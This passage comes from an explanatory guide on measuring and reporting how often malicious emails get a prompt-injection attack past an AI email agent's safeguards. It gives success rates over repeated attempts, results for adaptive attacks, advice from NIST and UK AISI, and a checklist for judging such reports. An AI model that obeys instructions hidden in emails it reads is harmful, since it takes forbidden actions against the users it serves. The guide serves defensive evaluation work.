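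The log doesn't directly measure what 1,000 emails would do. A power law through the results at 10 and 100 attempts predicts an ASR@1,000 of 57%, and one through the results at 50 and 100 predicts 64%. Without assuming a curve, the evaluator can say only that the rate for this kind of attack lies between 40% and 99.4%, and this range ignores sampling error. An evaluator who wants to publish a forecast should give all of these figures. The company in the example doesn't need a forecast, since it doesn't expect anyone to send 1,000 emails to the same person.

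### The paragraph to print

Few readers will study the form, so the main text needs a paragraph that makes sense alone. For the email agent, it could be:

> In October 2026, testers sent version 3.1 of the agent 100 malicious emails for each of 40 forbidden actions, with the injection filter on. Of these emails, 4.2% worked (95% range 1% to 8%). At least one email worked for 17% of the actions within ten attempts (8% to 27%) and for 40% within 100 (25% to 55%). The company assumes that 100 is the most an outsider could send one employee before somebody noticed. For the ten severe actions, the rates were 0.2% for a single email, 2% within ten attempts and 20% within 100. An attacker who sent one email for each of the 40 actions, and needed only one to work, would succeed about 88% of the time. Reviewers read every apparent success and 300 of the failures. The test does not cover attackers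 who adapt their emails to this agent, or who send more than 100 emails per action.

The all-of-3 rate belongs in the full results, not in the paragraph, because none of the company's likely attackers needs three successes in a row. Printing 0.6% beside the other figures would mostly make hurried readers more likely to quote the wrong number.

The limitation about attackers who adapt is the most serious. NIST's 2025 report *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes a good way to test for it. The red team developed its attacks on a random subset of tasks and measured them on tasks it had held back. These tailored attacks raised the success rate on an older model from 11% to 81%, and they also worked in three other simulated settings. The company could use the same method by letting testers practise on 20 of the actions and scoring their attacks on the other 20.

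### How the form compares with published advice

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that evaluators define what they are measuring, compare only quantities that mean the same thing, check that complying with each test request would count as harmful, and report the judge's accuracy separately for each system and attack method. The form covers most of this. They treat the attacker's resources as one part of the threat model, so their recommendations don't single out a budget or a curve. They also note that red teaming doesn't always need to produce a number, because sometimes the aim is just to show that a failure is possible. The two emails that triggered severe actions would be worth sending to the engineers even if the company never calculated a rate.

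Nguyen and colleagues ask for a longer record that includes every prompt and response in order, along with failed calls, retries and the scores that caused each search to stop. They also recommend a curve of success against budget and, where possible, a final judge that played no part in guiding the attack. They acknowledge that in two of their own attacks the same model did both the guiding and the final judging. Another researcher would need this record to recalculate the figures, so the form should accompany it.

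Ulurmak and Kurban list six things without which a safety result is hard to interpret. Five roughly match lines in the form: the forbidden behaviour, the attacker's access, the budget and stopping rule, the judge, and the exact version and settings of the system. The sixth, which is easy to forget, is how much the safeguards hinder honest users. The safeguards line includes figures on ordinary tasks for this reason, since a filter that blocked every email would reduce the attack success rate to zero but make the agent useless.

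Official guidance covers attackers' effort more fully than their number of attempts. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft for public comment, advises developers to compare their red team's expertise, resources and time with those of a real attacker. If the red team has less, the developer should compensate by making the team's task easier, for instance by giving it more access to the model. The developer should then record the time, resources and access the team had. This record is effectively an attacker profile, though the advice on red teaming doesn't mention a number of attempts.

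The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI is similar. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign up must be at least as good as the relevant misusers at getting results from a model, and must test their safeguards under adversarial pressure. The appendix on evaluations suggests giving evaluators at least 20 business days to design, run and analyse most evaluations, but it doesn't give this as the attacker's budget. The Commission describes the chapter as relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models, so it wouldn't cover a firm that builds an email agent on another company's model.

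The newest international guidance comes from NAAIMES, a network whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) excludes safeguard testing and red teaming, but some of its general advice still applies, such as checking an automated judge against human judgements on a representative sample.

Guidance from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) comes closest to the approach here. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers state what their safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and under what assumptions. Its *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains how to estimate the effort needed to get past the safeguards and use that estimate in a model of overall risk, as in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues. The clearest official advice on attempts is still in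 NIST's hijacking report, which concludes that testing several attempts may give a more realistic estimate wherever attackers can repeat an attack. NIST used 25 attempts but didn't propose that number as a standard.

### Objections

When every goal has some chance of success, a large k pushes every model towards 100%, and the metric stops separating good models from bad ones. If attempts succeed 1% of the time on every goal for one model and 10% for another, both have an ASR@1,000 of practically 100%. The first takes 69 attempts to reach 50% and the second takes seven, and a reader can see this difference on the curve. UK AISI found a fortyfold difference in expert effort between two models even though its experts broke both. If the attacker in the profile has 1,000 attempts, 100% is still the correct result for both models. It is useless for ranking them, but a buyer may need to know that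 neither would withstand that attacker.

Headline figures at a high k can also exaggerate everyday risk. Ulurmak and Kurban rightly warn that a high success rate for an adaptive attacker doesn't necessarily describe the risk from ordinary users. The remedy is to publish the everyday figure as well. Suppose a customer has 1,000 employees who each receive 50 emails a day, and one email in 10,000 is malicious. The agent then reads five malicious emails a day, and at a 4.2% success rate it follows the instructions in one of them about every five days. The customer should plan for that rate in an ordinary month and use the 40% figure for a month when an attacker is targeting a particular employee.

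The evaluator can compute the whole curve from a single log, which weakens the objection that it costs too much. At ten cents per attempt, the 4,000 emails cost $400. The main decision is how to divide the emails among actions. If the attacker in the profile would stop at ten emails, the company would do better to test 400 actions with ten emails each. That would reduce the margin of error on ASR@10 from about nine percentage points to about four, but it wouldn't measure success in longer campaigns. Attempts by human experts cost far more, but the evaluator can plot the success rate against hours just by recording when each success happened.

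Detailed figures can help attackers. Someone who sends two emails in pursuit of two randomly chosen actions has about an 8% chance of at least one success, compared with 75% for someone who knows which two actions are the weakest. The company should therefore publish the curve and the split by severity, which don't identify the weak actions, and keep the results for each action private until it has fixed them. This conflicts with the advice from Nguyen and colleagues to release the text of every goal, which suits research on public models better than tests of a product in use. UK AISI suggests a workable compromise, in which outside reviewers see the developer's full justification and the public sees a version with sensitive details removed.

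The last objection is that any stated budget soon goes out of date as automation gets cheaper. That is true, but a curve over attempts doesn't depend on prices. If an attacker who could afford ten emails can now afford 100, the reader can use the same curve and read off 40% instead of 17%. This works only if the evaluator tested well beyond the current budget, which is one use for the margin of safety that NIST recommends. Readers can also tell from the stated reason for the cap which changes would affect it. The company chose 100 because it expects people to notice a longer campaign, so cheaper software wouldn't change the cap, but a way to make the emails look unrelated would.

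Better attacks change the curve itself, so no choice of k protects against them. The company has to date its results, repeat the test when new attacks appear, and watch for signs of trouble during deployment, as UK AISI also advises.

### Checking someone else's report

A claim and its metric probably don't match if:

- The report describes a system as "robust to determined attackers", but the figure comes from single attempts.
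- The report gives a percentage without stating whether it is a share of attempts or of goals.
- The claim is about new attacks, but the testers used only a fixed list of old ones.
- The result is zero, and the report doesn't state how many goals and attempts it covers.
- The value of k is larger than the number of attempts at each goal, and nobody has labelled the figure a forecast.
- The claim is about severe harm, but the figure is an average over goals that are mostly minor.
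- The report compares two models that faced different budgets, goals or judges.
- An AI judge labelled a large number of attempts, and no person read the successes.
- The testers had safeguards switched on that ordinary customers don't get.
- The developer relies on bans to stop attackers, but doesn't report how quickly it detects them or how easily they can open new accounts.
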